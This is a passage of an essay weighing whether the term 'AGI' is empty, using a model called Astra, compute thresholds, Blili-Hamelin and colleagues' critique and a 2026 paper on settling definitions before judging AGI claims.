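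The legal threshold is the easiest to check. Brockman said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for this kind of hardware, together they would perform 10²⁰ a second and pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. They would pass the 10²⁶ in the American senators' bill in under twelve days.

### Is the term empty?

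The same model thus meets one definition, fails another and has an unknown result on several more, though all are meant to define the same thing. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) had already argued, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, that the field should stop aiming at AGI because the term leads researchers into several traps. In the "illusion of consensus", people use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. In the "goal lottery", researchers adopt a goal with little scientific or social merit because of luck or money, and the paper's example is OpenAI's economic definition. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

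They also think vagueness damages the science, because almost any good result can be presented afterwards as a step towards AGI, whereas a precise hypothesis can turn out to be wrong. They object to treating AGI as a purely technical target, since choosing a definition partly means choosing what machines ought to do for people. They don't mind disagreement itself, since people can learn from arguing about disputed concepts such as privacy and fairness. They recommend several specific goals instead of one vague one, and want more disciplines and communities to help choose them.

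Huang's two announcements illustrate the illusion of consensus, since most people who read the second would not have known that he had accepted a quite different test in March. But work on AGI has also produced specific goals, such as solving Chollet's puzzles. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical even of these, because they think such tests encourage companies to chase high scores for publicity. The coverage of Astra's 99.9% score supports their point about publicity, though the games did measure something that earlier models couldn't do.

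*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes keeping the term AGI but settling its definition before judging any claim about it. The paper, published in June 2026, tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychologists' lists of abilities or efficient learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. The paper's evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's success at learning new games has since weakened at least one of the negative findings.

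The paper also asks who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may change it. Huang's announcement does badly on these questions because he gave no definition, had an interest in the outcome and certified the result himself. Forrester does better because it published its definition thirteen months earlier, but it was both author and judge, and it sells advice to companies wondering what to do about AI. Answering these questions wouldn't end the dispute, but it would show whether two people disagreed about Astra itself or about what a word means.

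The vagueness of "AGI" did little harm while every machine was far from meeting any definition of it. In the same way, a family driving from Naples to the Alps knows which way to go for most of a day, and only in the foothills might they argue about whether they have arrived. This is a good reply to the charge that the term was empty all along. On this view, the quarrel of September 2026 is what one would expect if the machines had come close to meeting the definitions.

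The reply works only as long as progress toward one definition is generally progress toward the others. For a long time it was, because a machine that was better at learning, remembering and planning came closer to meeting nearly all of them. The definitions are now starting to diverge. A company that wants to meet OpenAI's definition has to make its systems more autonomous, while Bengio wants a machine that knows a great deal but pursues no goals. The reply also doesn't answer Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main complaint, because people can know which direction leads to a goal and still have good reasons to choose a different one.
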